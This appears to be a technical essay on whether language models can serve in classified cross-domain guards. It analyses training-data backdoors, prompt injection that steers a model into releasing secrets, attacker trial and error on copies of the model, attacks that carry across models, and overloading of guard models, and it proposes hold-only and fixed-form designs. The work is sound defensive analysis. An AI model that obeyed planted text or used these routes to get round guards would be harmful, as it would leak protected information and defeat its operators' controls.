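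The company rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B then produced identical output in 1,000 repeated runs, with a slowdown of about 61.5 per cent. On a shared server, one request that needs repeatable output can slow all the others. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56 per cent slowdown across a batch of 11 requests when only one needed repeatable output.

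Some methods make output repeatable with less overhead. *LLM-42* proposes generating text quickly, checking it with a repeatable calculation, and going back if the two disagree. Most of the saving comes from doing this only for requests that need repeatable output. A guard would save less, because every release decision should be repeatable. *CoRun* keeps the fast calculations and pads each batch to a fixed shape, because most of these calculations then give a token the same result wherever it sits in the batch.

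Repeatability has to hold across the whole system, not only in the arithmetic. Servers also split long prompts into pieces, reuse stored results from earlier requests and guess several tokens ahead. *Vosti* (2026) points out that mistakes in any of these steps can change the model's input or the order of its calculations. Engineers would also have to re-establish repeatability after replacing the hardware or updating the software.

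This is ordinary engineering, though, and a guard's owner could simplify it by running one item at a time on dedicated hardware. An unrepeatable model is a good reason to reject a particular product but a weak reason to reject language models in general. Making the model repeatable also does little for the other three properties, because a repeatable model that mistakes the sentence about the cloud for a weather report will do so on all 1,000 runs.

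### What remains after repeatability

An evaluator who knows a filter's word list can predict what it will do with a new paragraph, but the only reliable way to find out what a language model will do is to run it. Models usually give similar answers to similar inputs, though the exceptions can be hard to anticipate. In Larooij and Graus's experiment, for instance, adding examples to the prompt made one model miss more.

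A more basic difficulty is that conformity requires a specification to check the model's output against. A word-list filter's specification can be one line, such as "hold the item if it contains any string on this list". A model would need something like "hold the item if an informed reader could learn a protected fact from it", which leaves undefined who the reader is, what the reader already knows and how confident the reader must be. Two experts could apply it to the same paragraph and disagree, with no formal rule to decide between them. Engineers can prove that a short program forces the model's answer to be either "hold" or "pass", but this only shows that the answer has the right form, not that it is correct.

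That gap also limits neural-network verification, which means mathematically proving facts about a network's output for a whole range of inputs. In *Reluplex* (2017), an early success, Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of small networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, and the properties concerned measurable quantities such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. The researchers also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

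Many later proofs concern robustness, such as a proof that no change below a certain size to any pixel of an image will alter the network's answer. Text has no equally natural measure of a small change, because inserting "not" reverses a sentence's meaning while a complete rewrite may preserve it. Engineers can define a list of permitted substitutions, but 20 words with five alternatives each already give about 95 trillion versions. Verification tools calculate limits on the network's output instead of testing each version, but these limits tend to become too loose to be useful in large, deep networks. Even a successful proof would show only that the model gives every version the same answer, not that the answer is correct.

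Better provers, including AI systems that write proofs, could let people verify larger networks. Verification would still require a precise statement to prove, and nobody has one for "this paragraph gives away the radar's range".

The last option for analysis is to look inside the model, as interpretability researchers do when they try to work out which internal features produce its behaviour. A model's running code is fairly short, but its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model by current standards, has about 9 billion weights, or 30,000 for every instruction in the largest estimate for GCOS III. Weights are not instructions, however, and an engineer can learn almost nothing from reading one by itself.

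Interpretability has made progress, but it cannot yet replace verification because researchers cannot fully explain how a large model reaches its answers. Interpretability tools might help an investigator understand why a model released something, or flag a suspicious decision for a person to review. An evaluator could not use them to rule out undiscovered behaviour.

### Where the weights came from

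Anderson's panel worried about trap doors, which are hidden ways a programmer might leave in the software to bypass its security checks. A manufacturer that maintained its own operating system could insert one, and the Air Force would have no way to rule it out. The panel therefore wanted fully cleared people to write the security functions in a controlled environment. It also distrusted compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, and wanted developers to either certify them or check their output independently.

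Hardly any language model could pass such a test. Developers train models on text from the internet, most of it written by people nobody has cleared or even identified. An agency that wants to run a model on its own high side will probably start from a company's published weights. TorchSight, the scanner with the lowest error rates in the classification experiments, builds on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A digital signature can prove that an agency received the weights the developer released, but it can't show what the model learned from its training data.

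Someone who can add to the training data may be able to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a poisoned classifier could work normally except that it always passes paragraphs containing a certain odd phrase. If the phrase is five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, so an evaluator has practically no chance of finding it by trying phrases at random.

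Such a backdoor can survive even if the agency trains the model further on its own trustworthy documents. If none of those documents contains the trigger, the hidden behaviour never appears during the training, so nothing corrects it.

The problem recurs with each update. When engineers change a conventional filter, they can list the altered lines, and a delta assessment can focus on those and whatever depends on them. Retraining a model may change every weight. A developer can describe the purpose of the update, such as better handling of aircraft reports, but cannot confine its effects to that purpose, so the delta assessment in effect becomes a full one. Changing the prompt raises the same problem on a smaller scale, and a site would have to do that whenever its classification guide changed.

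An agency could freeze the model and accept that it will fall behind newer ones. This is reasonable for a guard, whose owners already prefer stability to novelty, but the agency gives up some of the improvement that makes language models attractive. If laboratory assessment takes months and developers release better models every few months, an approved model will nearly always be out of date.

### How much testing can establish

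If nobody can prove that a model behaves correctly, evaluators have to rely on testing it. Suppose a model has an unknown miss rate *p*, and testers give it *n* independent sensitive items chosen at random from the traffic it will handle. The chance that it catches all of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*. When *n* is large,

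*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model catches all of 1,000 sensitive items, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A guard that handles 500 sensitive items a day could still leak one or two of them daily at that rate.

To support a claim that the model misses no more than one sensitive item in a million, the testers would need to run about three million sensitive items with no failures. If the model missed one, they would need about 4.7 million. The imaginary guard would take more than 16 years to receive three million sensitive items. If an expert spent five minutes confirming the right answer for each, the work would take about 250,000 hours, or more than 140 working years. The experts would also have to make mistakes far less often than once in a million items, or their errors would make the result unreliable.

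Testers could generate artificial items much faster, perhaps with another language model. But 1,000 rewordings of one report are not 1,000 independent trials, because a model that classifies the first correctly will probably classify the rest correctly too. The calculation also applies only to items like those in the sample, so a test built from artificial reports measures the miss rate only for artificial reports.

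The calculation fails when an adversary chooses the input. A model might miss only one in ten million of the sensitive paragraphs that analysts naturally write, but a disloyal analyst who discovers one of those paragraphs, or the phrasing that causes the miss, can use it every day. The miss rate for that analyst's traffic is then 100 per cent, regardless of the average.

Hiring people to attack the model is more informative than random testing, but it has a limit that Anderson's panel recognised when discussing "tiger teams", experts who tried to break into computer systems. A successful break-in revealed a flaw, but a failed attempt left the system's security unknown because the result depended so heavily on the team's skill. The panel added that no known tiger team had yet failed.

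Even for a conventional word-list filter, three million successful searches would not prove that it finds its codewords wherever they appear. But an engineer can read the search procedure and show that it compares every position in the text with every entry on the list, which proves the point for documents of any length. Testing then only has to catch mistakes in the analysis, such as a wrong assumption about the hardware, whereas for a language model it has to provide nearly all of the evidence.

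### Word lists and human reviewers

Existing guards do not seem to do any better on the most important question. A word-list filter may be repeatable, predictable, analysable and faithful to its specification, and it will still pass the sentence about the cloud. Difficult prose then goes to a human reviewer whose decisions are not repeatable, whose judgement nobody has verified, and who may be on the two-hundredth document of the day. It is not clear why evaluators should hold a model to a standard they have never applied to that reviewer.

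This objection is strong and partly correct. High assurance in a word-list filter is assurance only that it finds certain strings. A buyer who takes the certificate as evidence that the guard keeps secrets in general has misunderstood it. Any protection a guard offers against leaking secrets in ordinary prose already depends on fallible human judgement. A fair comparison of models with reviewers on that task would use their error rates, and a model could make fewer mistakes.

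This doesn't mean a model could take over the filter's job or the reviewer's authority. Administrators know that a word list cannot detect a paraphrase, so they can send free text to a person and let fixed-format messages through. They cannot define as clearly what a language model will miss.

Human errors are also harder to exploit on a large scale than a model's. Reviewers differ in habits and knowledge, and a disloyal sender cannot copy one to practise on. If the guard uses a published model, the sender could run an exact copy at home, try thousands of wordings, and submit only one that passes. Repeatability makes this easier, because a wording that passes on the copy should also pass on the guard if the prompt and software are the same. An agency can make this harder by keeping its prompt and its own training of the model secret, but the sender may work closely enough with the agency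 to learn them.

The objection does succeed against a blanket rule that nothing unverified may assist a guard, since the reviewer is unverified too. If release still requires the existing filters and the reviewer's approval, adding a model that can only place a hold does not weaken what evaluators have established about those checks. The model would still need to be isolated from the other filters, because the software and graphics drivers that run it are large and complex, and an attacker who took control of them might reach the rest of the guard. Evaluators know how to assess that kind of isolation, so they could approve the arrangement without deciding whether the model understands the classification guide.

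## How prompt injection can turn the model into a downgrade path

Prompt injection lets text inside a document change how a model treats the rest of it. If the model's verdict also releases items, whoever wrote that text has some control over what reaches the low side, which makes the model a downgrade path that no official approved.

The argument has four premises:

1. The model has to read text that people other than its operator wrote.
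2. Some of those people may be hostile, or an attacker may have compromised their accounts or computers.
3. A language model cannot reliably separate its operator's instructions from text in the material it reads.
4. The model's verdict has the authority to release an item.

If all four are true, someone who writes text that the model reads can influence what the guard releases. This doesn't establish how often an attempt would succeed, so a defender of the model can still argue that the influence is too small to matter.

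Existing filters already meet most of these conditions, and only the claim about instructions and data is specific to language models. A word-list filter also reads text by strangers, some of them hostile, and at some sites an item that passes every filter crosses without further approval. A guard almost certainly has to read what other people wrote. An agency could limit the model to machine-generated messages in fixed formats, but ordinary filters handle those well.

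### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code into machine instructions, had a licence to write files in a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

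The user had no right to access the billing file, but the compiler did, and the user could tell the compiler where to write. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the company's licence for the statistics and the user's permissions for the debugging output. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using. The code had been correct until the company added the licence.

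A releasing model would be in a similar position. The network owners give it the authority to release, but some of the text that influences it comes from people who wrote the documents and may have no such authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have needed a token for the billing file and would not have had one. This works because an ordinary program can keep its tokens apart, whereas a language model processes the operator's text and the document writer's text in the same calculation.

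Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar diagnosis in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with SQL injection. In SQL injection, a website inserts a visitor's entry into a database command, and an attacker writes an entry that the database runs as part of that command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the entry separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. David C argues that language models allow no such fix, because inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

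He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks developers may never fully solve prompt injection. In his view, developers use training and markers to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself doesn't make. He also warns against blocking known attack phrases, since an attacker can reword them endlessly. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. He was writing for developers in general, but a link between a Secret network and a coalition network clearly has little tolerance for that risk.

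David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, a model that reads a stranger's email on a Secret network could not release anything, because the stranger could not release anything either.

### Robust declassification

Such a guard lacks a property called robust declassification. Zdancewic and Myers introduced it for abstract models of computer systems in *Robust Declassification* (2001), long before anyone proposed using a language model in a guard. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic applied it to programs in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (2006).

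A stricter condition, noninterference, forbids secret information from affecting public output at all, so a guard that releases anything from the high side breaks it. Robust declassification allows releases but requires that attackers cannot affect what information the system releases or whether it releases any. An attacker who interferes with the system then learns no more than one who only watches it.

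Myers and colleagues illustrate this with a short program. If *x* is true, the program copies a secret *z* into a variable that anyone can read. An attacker can control whether a secret is released by changing *x*, or which secret is released by replacing *z*. The release is robust only if attackers can affect neither. In a guard whose model can release items, *z* is the item and *x* is the model's verdict. The verdict depends on everything the model reads, so anyone who wrote part of that text may be able to change *x*.

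Suppose the analyst submits paragraph seven with the sentence "Seen from the air at 04:10, through heavy cloud" still in it, and with an email from a local road contractor pasted below. In one run, the email only lists closed roads, and the model holds the item because of the sentence about the cloud. In another run, the email also contains text meant to steer the model, and the model passes the item. The secret and the analyst's actions were the same in both runs. The release was not robust, because the contractor's text alone determined whether the secret reached the coalition.

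A strict test needs four runs, as Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) explain in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*. With only two, the output might differ just because the two emails differ. To show that a secret came out, a tester has to vary the secret as well as the attacker's text. Suppose the classification guide protects how the government found the mines, which was either from the air or through an informer:

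| How the government found the mines | Ordinary email | Email with text meant for the model |
|---|---|---|
| From the air | Model holds the item | Coalition reads "seen from the air" |
| Through an informer | Model holds the item | Coalition reads "reported by an informer" |

If the contractor sends the ordinary email, a reader on the low side receives nothing in either case, so only the other email lets the reader tell which is true.

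The general condition can be written with a function *G*(*s*, *a*), which stands for everything an observer on the low side sees when the secret is *s* and the attacker's text is *a*. Leaving aside programs that never finish, release is robust if, for all secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂ and all attacker texts *a* and *a*′,

*G*(*s*₁, *a*) = *G*(*s*₂, *a*) implies *G*(*s*₁, *a*′) = *G*(*s*₂, *a*′).

In other words, if one text leaves the observer unable to tell two secrets apart, no other text may make it possible.

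A guard that released every item would satisfy this condition, because no attacker could make it reveal more, but it would be useless. Myers and colleagues say that robustness alone does not show that a release is secure. It covers only the danger that someone exploits the release mechanism.

They also showed how to check a program for robustness before it runs. The programmer labels each variable with its secrecy and trustworthiness, and the checker allows a release only where attackers can influence neither the data nor the decision to release it. A program that released data based on a model's verdict would fail this check if the model's input included the contractor's email.

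An engineer could get past the check by endorsing the verdict, that is, declaring it trusted even though untrusted text influenced it. Endorsement is sometimes harmless. In one example from Myers and colleagues, a business sells confidential information and lets each customer choose between two items. The choice determines what the program releases, but the seller is content with either item as long as the customer pays. A weaker guarantee, qualified robustness, covers such programs by assuming that an endorsed value could be anything. For a guard, that would mean assuming that the verdict on any item could be either "hold" or "pass", so the guarantee would not limit an attacker's influence over whether the guard releases the item.

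Cecchetti and colleagues found that endorsement needs a separate limit. In their example of a sealed-bid auction, Bob cannot read Alice's bid but can submit "Alice's bid plus one", and the auctioneer endorses the result as if Bob had picked the number himself. To prevent this, they require transparent endorsement, which means a program may endorse information only if whoever supplied it could have read it. They call this rule combined with robust declassification "nonmalleable information flow".

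A guard could face a problem like Bob's bid if a model rewrote paragraph seven and the contractor's email as a single text. The contractor might influence that text without being able to read the secrets in it. Nonmalleable information flow doesn't allow a program to endorse or release information that is both secret and open to an attacker's influence, so the text would have to stay on the high side.

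### Hostile text on the high side

Clearances reduce the risk of hostile text on a Secret network but don't remove it, because a text's classification limits who may read it without showing who wrote it. The rules that Bell and LaPadula formalised stop information from moving down to lower classifications but let it move up, and intelligence work depends on that upward movement. Analysts collect foreign news reports, web pages, captured documents and messages from people like the contractor. When an analyst quotes one of these in a Secret report, the quotation is handled as part of a Secret document even though a stranger wrote it.

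An agency could mark each passage with its origin and keep outside text away from the model. This would help, although someone would have to review that text another way, and the markings could get lost when people copy and paste. A person who summarises an email in their own words will probably leave out any text meant for a model, but an automatic summary or translation might keep it.

Some cleared people are disloyal, and others work on computers that an attacker has taken over. Prompt injection is a risk if any hostile text may reach the model, and no agency could rule that out for a network that imports mail.

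### Injection rates in 2026

It is harder to dismiss the reply that newer models resist injection, because test results have improved quickly.

The largest public test was a competition that the company Gray Swan ran with several AI laboratories and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The models acted as agents that carried out tasks for a user with tools such as email and a web browser. Each participant could plant text in one thing the agent read, such as an email, a file or a web page. To succeed, the text usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

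OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again (The Hacker News, 2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August results for GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the September results for its successor. The system card also includes an outside test with 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, VentureBeat reports how the success rate of attacks grew with the number of attempts.

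| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public competition | 8.5% of attempts | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition | 0.5% of attempts | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a constrained environment | 0% within 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
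| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, text planted in content | 3.77% of attempts | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, text planted in content | 0.21% of attempts | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 27.0% within 15 attempts | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collected attacks | 8.5% within 15 attempts | OpenAI |

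These figures are shares of attacks, not of documents, so a guard that nobody attacks would lose nothing through injection. The failure rate on OpenAI's own test of planted text also fell by a factor of about 18 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The premise that models cannot "reliably" separate instructions from data is therefore a claim about how often they fail, and that rate is changing.

Still, the low figures are weaker evidence than they seem. OpenAI trained Astra with GPT-Red's methods and then measured it with GPT-Red's tests, which may partly explain why the result was 0.21 per cent there but worse on Gray Swan's attacks. A near-perfect score may also only show that the test's attacks are too weak. When OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, it reported that its latest models already scored near the maximum on the commonly used robustness tests, while its earlier models were highly vulnerable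 to the new attacker.

Success rates also vary greatly with the setting. Every attempt against one version of Claude failed in one environment, but attacks on the same version succeeded in most of the tests in another. None of the published tests used a model in a guard to apply a classification guide. That task might be easier to attack than the ones in the competition, where an attacker had to make an agent do something clearly against the user's interests. An attacker at a guard needs only the verdict "pass", which the model routinely gives to harmless items.

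The competition also favoured attackers because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability. However, the rates average over participants of very different skill. Participants found a working attack against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 13 of 37 scenarios. Against every model, the number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

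An attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts, though more slowly if the attempts are not independent. For Claude Opus 4.6, eight independent attempts at 17.8 per cent each would have given a 79 per cent chance of at least one success, but attackers needed about 200 attempts to reach that level. Evidently, nearly every attack fails in some situations, while in others one succeeds within a few attempts, and a guard's owner would need to know which kind of situation theirs was.

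A new model may not resist prompt injection better than its predecessor. According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injection. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship between capability and resistance. An agency that upgraded its model for better judgement about secrets could therefore make the guard easier to manipulate.

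### A second model as a check

An agency might have a second model check the first and release an item only if both models pass it. If one model failed on 0.5 per cent of attacks and the other on 1 per cent, and their failures were independent, only one attack in 20,000 would get past both.

Dziemian and colleagues tested how often attacks that break one model also break others by running 2,679 successful attacks from the competition against every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break, succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time against each of the other models. If an attack has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting past Opus 4.5 and then a 44 per cent chance of getting past a second model, the low end of that range, about one attack in 450 gets past both. That is 44 times the rate expected if the two models' failures were independent.

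The researchers suspect a common weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models from several developers.

The figure of one in 450 may not apply directly to a guard. Forty-four attacks is a small sample. Participants could also adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another, which may have made the models' failures look more closely related than they are. And an agency could give its second model a different task, such as looking only for text addressed to a model.

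A strong second model would stop many attacks designed for a weak first one. None of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded against Opus 4.5. A second model adds less when the first is already the strongest available, though in this experiment it would still have stopped between 19 and 56 per cent of the attacks that got past Opus 4.5. That is useful, but it doesn't make the pair a reliable barrier. An attacker who knows that the guard uses two models can also look for text that works on both.

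### What an attacker can learn from a missing message

GPT-Red uses its target's responses to improve, and participants in the competition could also read each model's response before choosing their next attempt. An outsider who plants text in an email to a Secret network gets no such feedback, and may not even know whether an analyst quoted the email. This lack of feedback is a good reason to expect lower success rates at a guard than in the tests.

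But an attacker can do the trial and error elsewhere. If the agency runs a published model, the attacker can practise on a copy, as a disloyal sender could. If the agency's model is secret, the attacker has to hope that an attack developed on another model will carry over. In the competition, attacks that had broken the most resistant models carried over well, but Gray Swan was able to publish 95 successful attacks on Qwen because none of them had worked on the closed models.

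An attacker who can see the low side also gets feedback from the guard. If the item arrives, the attack may have worked, and if it doesn't, the guard may have held it. An insider might receive a refusal notice. This is much less informative than a model's full response, but an attacker with enough time can learn from a series of yes-or-no answers.

A missing message can also reveal something about the secret. Suppose the coalition receives a road bulletin at 06:00 every day, and the model holds any bulletin that draws on aerial reports. On a morning without a bulletin, a reader could guess that the aircraft had flown. If someone outside could also influence which facts cause a hold, they could choose a question and learn the answer from whether the bulletin arrived. A model that can only hold messages would have this weakness too, since holding a message is enough to cause the leak.

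Many definitions of secure information flow ignore such signals. Cecchetti (2025), in *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage*, gives the example of a phone app that may tell its server which region the user is in but not the exact location. The app might hang because of poor reception, which reveals a little about where the user is, and malicious code could make it hang on purpose to reveal the location. Banning all such leaks would make ordinary programs nearly impossible to write, but ignoring them would let the malicious code succeed. Cecchetti extends the idea of robust declassification to this case, so that a program may leak some information through whether it continues, provided that attackers cannot influence the leak. He checked the theorems behind this with a proof-checking program. By this standard, a guard's filter may sometimes crash and delay a bulletin, but a contractor's email may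 not help determine which bulletins arrive.

Limited feedback also helps the defender. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so failed attempts can expose them. At a success rate of 0.21 per cent, an attacker would need about 480 attempts on average. A guard already logs what each filter does, and someone who reviewed the log might notice hundreds of odd emails, although an attacker who has practised on a copy may need to send only one.

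### How much authority the verdict has

The model's authority is the only premise that the designer of a guard can choose. The others describe how intelligence staff work and what language models are like. How much injection can achieve depends on which of the four roles the model has.

In the releasing role, an attack that changes the model's verdict changes what crosses the guard, whereas in the labelling role it produces a wrong suggestion that a person can still reject. The protection this gives depends on whether that person reads the document or only the suggestion. Reading the model's written reason is not enough, because a model under an attacker's influence could give a sensible-sounding reason for marking a Secret paragraph as releasable. In most of the competition's scenarios, a successful attack had to leave the user with a reply that looked normal, and participants managed this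 thousands of times.

When redacting a document, the model could be led by planted text to keep a sentence it should have removed, or perhaps to hide the sentence's content in the words it chooses.

The guard is least exposed to prompt injection when the model only writes rules. Hostile text in a sample document might lead the model to omit terms from a draft word list, but administrators could still find the omission before installing the list. Designs that limit the model's authority try to bring the risk in its other roles closer to this level.

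### Comparison with a word-list filter

People can get a secret past a word-list filter by evading it, but they cannot instruct the filter to release it. They may be able to instruct a language model to do so by adding text to the item it inspects.

If paragraph seven contains the listed codename HERON, the filter will hold it, and it will still hold it after the analyst pastes the contractor's email underneath. Whatever the email says, the codename is still there. In general, for an item *D* and any separate passage *E*,

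if the filter holds *D*, it also holds *D* followed by *E*.

With a word list, the contractor could cause an extra hold by mentioning a listed word, but no added passage could turn a hold into a release. A language model gives no such guarantee, and in the example of the two runs, the contractor's text turned a hold into a release without changing the paragraph that contained the secret.

Getting a secret past a word list requires changing the words that express it, which usually takes someone on the high side who already knows the secret. Adding other text to the same item may be enough to get the secret past a model. An outsider who has never seen the secret can write that text, and the person who submits the item can be honest.

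Even the word list fails the strict definition of robustness, because the contractor could block a release by adding a codeword. But an attacker who does this learns less than one who does nothing. Cecchetti and colleagues make a related exception for what they call inept attacks, which cause a program to reveal less than it otherwise would. For a guard mainly concerned with movement from high to low, it is more useful to require only that nobody's text cause a release that would not have happened without it. Unlike a releasing model, a word list meets that condition for added passages.

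The word list compares less well with the model when a disloyal analyst writes the whole item, because the analyst can reword the secret in a minute and get past the list. A model might detect the reworded secret, so the analyst would have to find a description it does not detect or add text that steers it. Either may be harder than avoiding a few listed words.

Replacing word lists with a releasing model could therefore make it harder for insiders to get rephrased secrets past the guard, and would catch more honest mistakes, but it would also give outsiders a way to influence releases that they don't have now. An agency can avoid this trade-off for the secrets that its word list can recognise by keeping the list as a separate filter that every item must pass. Text that steers the model will have no effect on the list, so the guard will still hold any paragraph that mentions HERON.

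## Designs that limit what the model can release

Designers can't keep all hostile text away from a model, but they can limit what the guard does based on the model's output. Four designs do this. For each, a buyer needs to know whether hostile content can cause a release, what evaluators would have to verify, and how much of the benefit of using a model remains.

### A model that can only hold

The simplest design keeps the existing filters unchanged and adds the model as one more check. Each item still goes through the format check, the label check and the word list. The model receives a copy of the text and the relevant entries of the classification guide, and returns either "hold" or "no objection". A short ordinary program releases the original item only if it has passed every existing check and the model has returned "no objection".

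A held item goes to a reviewer. *Content Filtering* (2025), from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, already requires a similar review for other filters. Agencies must block, quarantine or drop anything a filter flags as suspicious until a trusted source other than the originator has reviewed and approved it.

Such a model cannot open a downgrade path by itself. Let *F* be the set of items that the existing checks would release and *M* the set to which the model has no objection. The guard releases only items in both sets, and

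*F* ∩ *M* ⊆ *F*,

whatever *M* contains. The contractor's email might stop the model from objecting to paragraph seven, but then the guard only does what it would have done without a model. The same limit applies if the model has a backdoor or answers at random. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, uses similar logic to control AI agents. An action needs several separate permissions, and a person's approval cannot make up for a missing one.

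The argument covers only the release of items. If the model holds the 06:00 road bulletin, a reader may still infer something from its absence.

Evaluators would have to verify that the model cannot alter the item or the other filters, and that the combining program ignores any output except the two permitted answers. The guard must also release the same file that the other filters inspected, not a copy that the model has handled. A digital signature from the release authority helps ensure this, because the guard can check it just before export, as GCSB requires for signed data. These safeguards do not depend on how well the model understands the classification guide, so evaluators need to test its judgement only to decide whether the model is useful enough to include.

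The model can catch secrets in prose that word lists miss, such as the sentence about the cloud. If the existing checks let 50 sensitive items through each day and the model caught 80 per cent of those, 10 would leak instead of 50. But the model would not speed anything up, because items that used to wait for a reviewer would still wait, and some that used to cross automatically would now wait too. With the traffic and the 1 per cent false-hold rate assumed earlier, the model would hold about 1,000 harmless items a day that used to cross automatically.

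An attacker can increase the number of false holds. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, made imperceptible changes to safe images so that guard models, which screen content for other AI systems, would reject them. The attack succeeded 84 per cent of the time. Someone who wanted to keep coalition drivers uninformed might similarly send the analyst a passage that makes the model hold every report quoting it.

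Attackers can also overload the model. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes inputs that make a guard model reason for so long that it runs out of time. In one test, the system blocked an action whenever the guard model exceeded a 30-second limit, and it blocked 34 of an agent's 55 actions. In another, a guard model that had exhausted its budget passed malicious content that it would normally have blocked. A more capable model may not help, because the attack exploits its ability to follow instructions, which grows with capability.

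If the model can only hold messages, the guard stays at least as strict as before whether a timeout counts as "no objection" or "hold". An attacker who can cause timeouts can bypass the model under the first default, leaving only the original guard's checks, and can stop the traffic under the second. For archive files that threaten to exhaust a filter's memory or processor, GCSB suggests stopping the inspection, blocking the file and alerting an administrator. Blocking is the safer default for protecting secrets, but operators who face hundreds of blocked warnings may switch the model off.

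A less visible drawback of adding the model is pressure to relax the other filters. Scott Sagan made a related argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, after the attacks of September 2001 led to calls for more armed guards at nuclear sites. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists three ways Sagan thought extra guards could reduce security. An added guard may cause the others to fail (common-mode error), people may do less because they expect others to do the work (social shirking), and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks (overcompensation). Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of the three.

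In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn cites interviews and other sources as some evidence that all three effects occurred at American nuclear plants. He says this shows only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that more guards might still help substantially.

The same thing could happen with a model. Suppose the existing checks miss 5 per cent of sensitive items, the model misses 10 per cent, and their errors are independent. Then 0.5 per cent of sensitive items get past both. If administrators then shorten the word list and reviewers read less carefully, the existing checks might miss 50 per cent. In that case 5 per cent get past both, the same as before the agency added the model. If an attacker can stop the model from flagging anything, 50 per cent get through, ten times the rate before the model was added. The agency should therefore keep measuring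 its other checks with the model switched off.

### A model that fills in a fixed form

A second design lets the model's output cross only as a form in which every value comes from a list. A form for road warnings might have fields for the hazard, place, time, urgency and alternative route. The model reads the analyst's report and chooses "mines", "north bridge", "before 06:00", "high" and "ford". An ordinary program checks each choice against the site's list of allowed values and rejects the whole form if any choice is not listed. Otherwise, the program writes a new message from a template, and the report itself stays on the high side.

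Limiting what the model can release suits the way guards already treat structured data. GCSB requires content validation for classified systems, and its examples include checking that numeric fields contain only numbers, that content has an acceptable length, and that XML files match a strict schema. A separate range check can reject a number that has the right format but an implausible value.

Researchers have used similar forms to protect AI agents from prompt injection. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which one model reads untrusted text and another takes actions. The first can send the second only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. A shopping agent, for example, receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each customer review instead of the review's text. An injected command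 does not fit into a score, and the attacks failed in all three of the paper's case studies.

A guard needs tighter limits than this, because it also has to stop secrets from leaving. An integer cannot serve as a command, but one with 1,000 digits can encode a paragraph of text, so each number needs a narrow range. Even a form with five fields and eight choices in each can carry up to 15 bits, so the guard also has to limit how many forms it releases in a given period.

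Valid fields can still be false. If text in the contractor's email leads the model to confuse the two bridges, it may report on the form that the militia mined the south bridge and that drivers should use the north one. Every value is on the list, but a driver who follows the advice will reach the mines. Jacob and colleagues exclude such misleading inputs from the attacks their design addresses. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the same limit in a system where a disposable copy of an agent reads untrusted material and returns a fixed-form answer. A hostile copy can still choose an allowed value that is false. An ordinary program could check the form against a trusted database of hazards, but if the database already held the warning, the agency would have little need for a model to extract it.

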